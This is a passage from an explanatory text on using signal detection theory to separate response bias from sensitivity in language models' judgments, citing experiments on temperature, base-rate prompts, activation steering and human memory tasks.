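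Signal detection theory predicts that a manipulation of bias will change the criterion, c, but not sensitivity. Cacioli expected temperature to act this way, but raising it changed c and also increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15. Accuracy fell, so the increase did not mean the models had become more knowledgeable. Temperature changes both the answer a model gives and the probability it assigns to that answer. Prompting the models to be cautious also failed to change bias alone, moving c by at most 0.11 and lowering sensitivity, measured by da, by 0.11 to 0.25.

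Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used a manipulation closer to those in human experiments. Six open-weight models, before and after post-training, judged whether German texts were by a human or an AI. The prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. In 24 of the 72 comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer in both conditions, so the criterion c couldn't change. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough in both conditions, c always changed reliably, while d′ did so in three. Chance alone should produce fewer than one reliable change in d′, so d′ wasn't perfectly stable, but it changed by only 0.10 on average.

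Dong and colleagues also shifted models' criterion without a significant change in sensitivity, both by altering the models' internal activations and by training models to imitate the altered versions. Criterion and sensitivity can therefore change more or less independently in language models.

However, these results don't justify calculating d′ from one pair of rates. Laubrock calculated it from the area under an ROC curve, using the difference between the log-probabilities that a model gave to "AI" and "human" for each text. That difference could still rank texts when a model gave them all the same answer. A single H and F would then both be near 0% or 100%, and the correction for extreme rates would largely determine d′. Even Laubrock's more informative d′ changed reliably in 28 of the 72 comparisons.

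The same approach could help with the restaurant reviews, because the three models that became stricter all have open weights. A researcher could read off the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" for each recommendation. Qwen might reject almost everything and still assign "accept" a higher probability for correct recommendations than for incorrect ones. If longer accounts left that ranking unchanged, "criterion only" would be right.

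Levi and colleagues ran the closest human counterpart to Laubrock's test, a word-memory experiment with 960 people. They told people that they had studied about 30% or about 70% of the test words and asked them to adjust their answers to match, although the true share was always half. People answered "old" 41% of the time when told 30% and 60% of the time when told 70%. The average ROC curves overlapped, so sensitivity had not changed. Yet d′ calculated from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates produced significant differences too often, while da had a false-positive rate of about 5%.

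People and models may respond to the same information very differently, though. People usually shift their criterion less than an ideal observer would, whereas five of Laubrock's six post-trained models shifted their log-odds by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. The direction of an effect may differ too. Explanations made people in Kim and colleagues' experiment more lenient, while accounts of checking made three of Chen and colleagues' models stricter, but the tasks differed and the models had instructions to act as quality-control reviewers. No people judged the restaurant recommendations, so we don't know whether people would have become stricter, like Qwen, become more lenient, or hardly changed, like the two Opus models.
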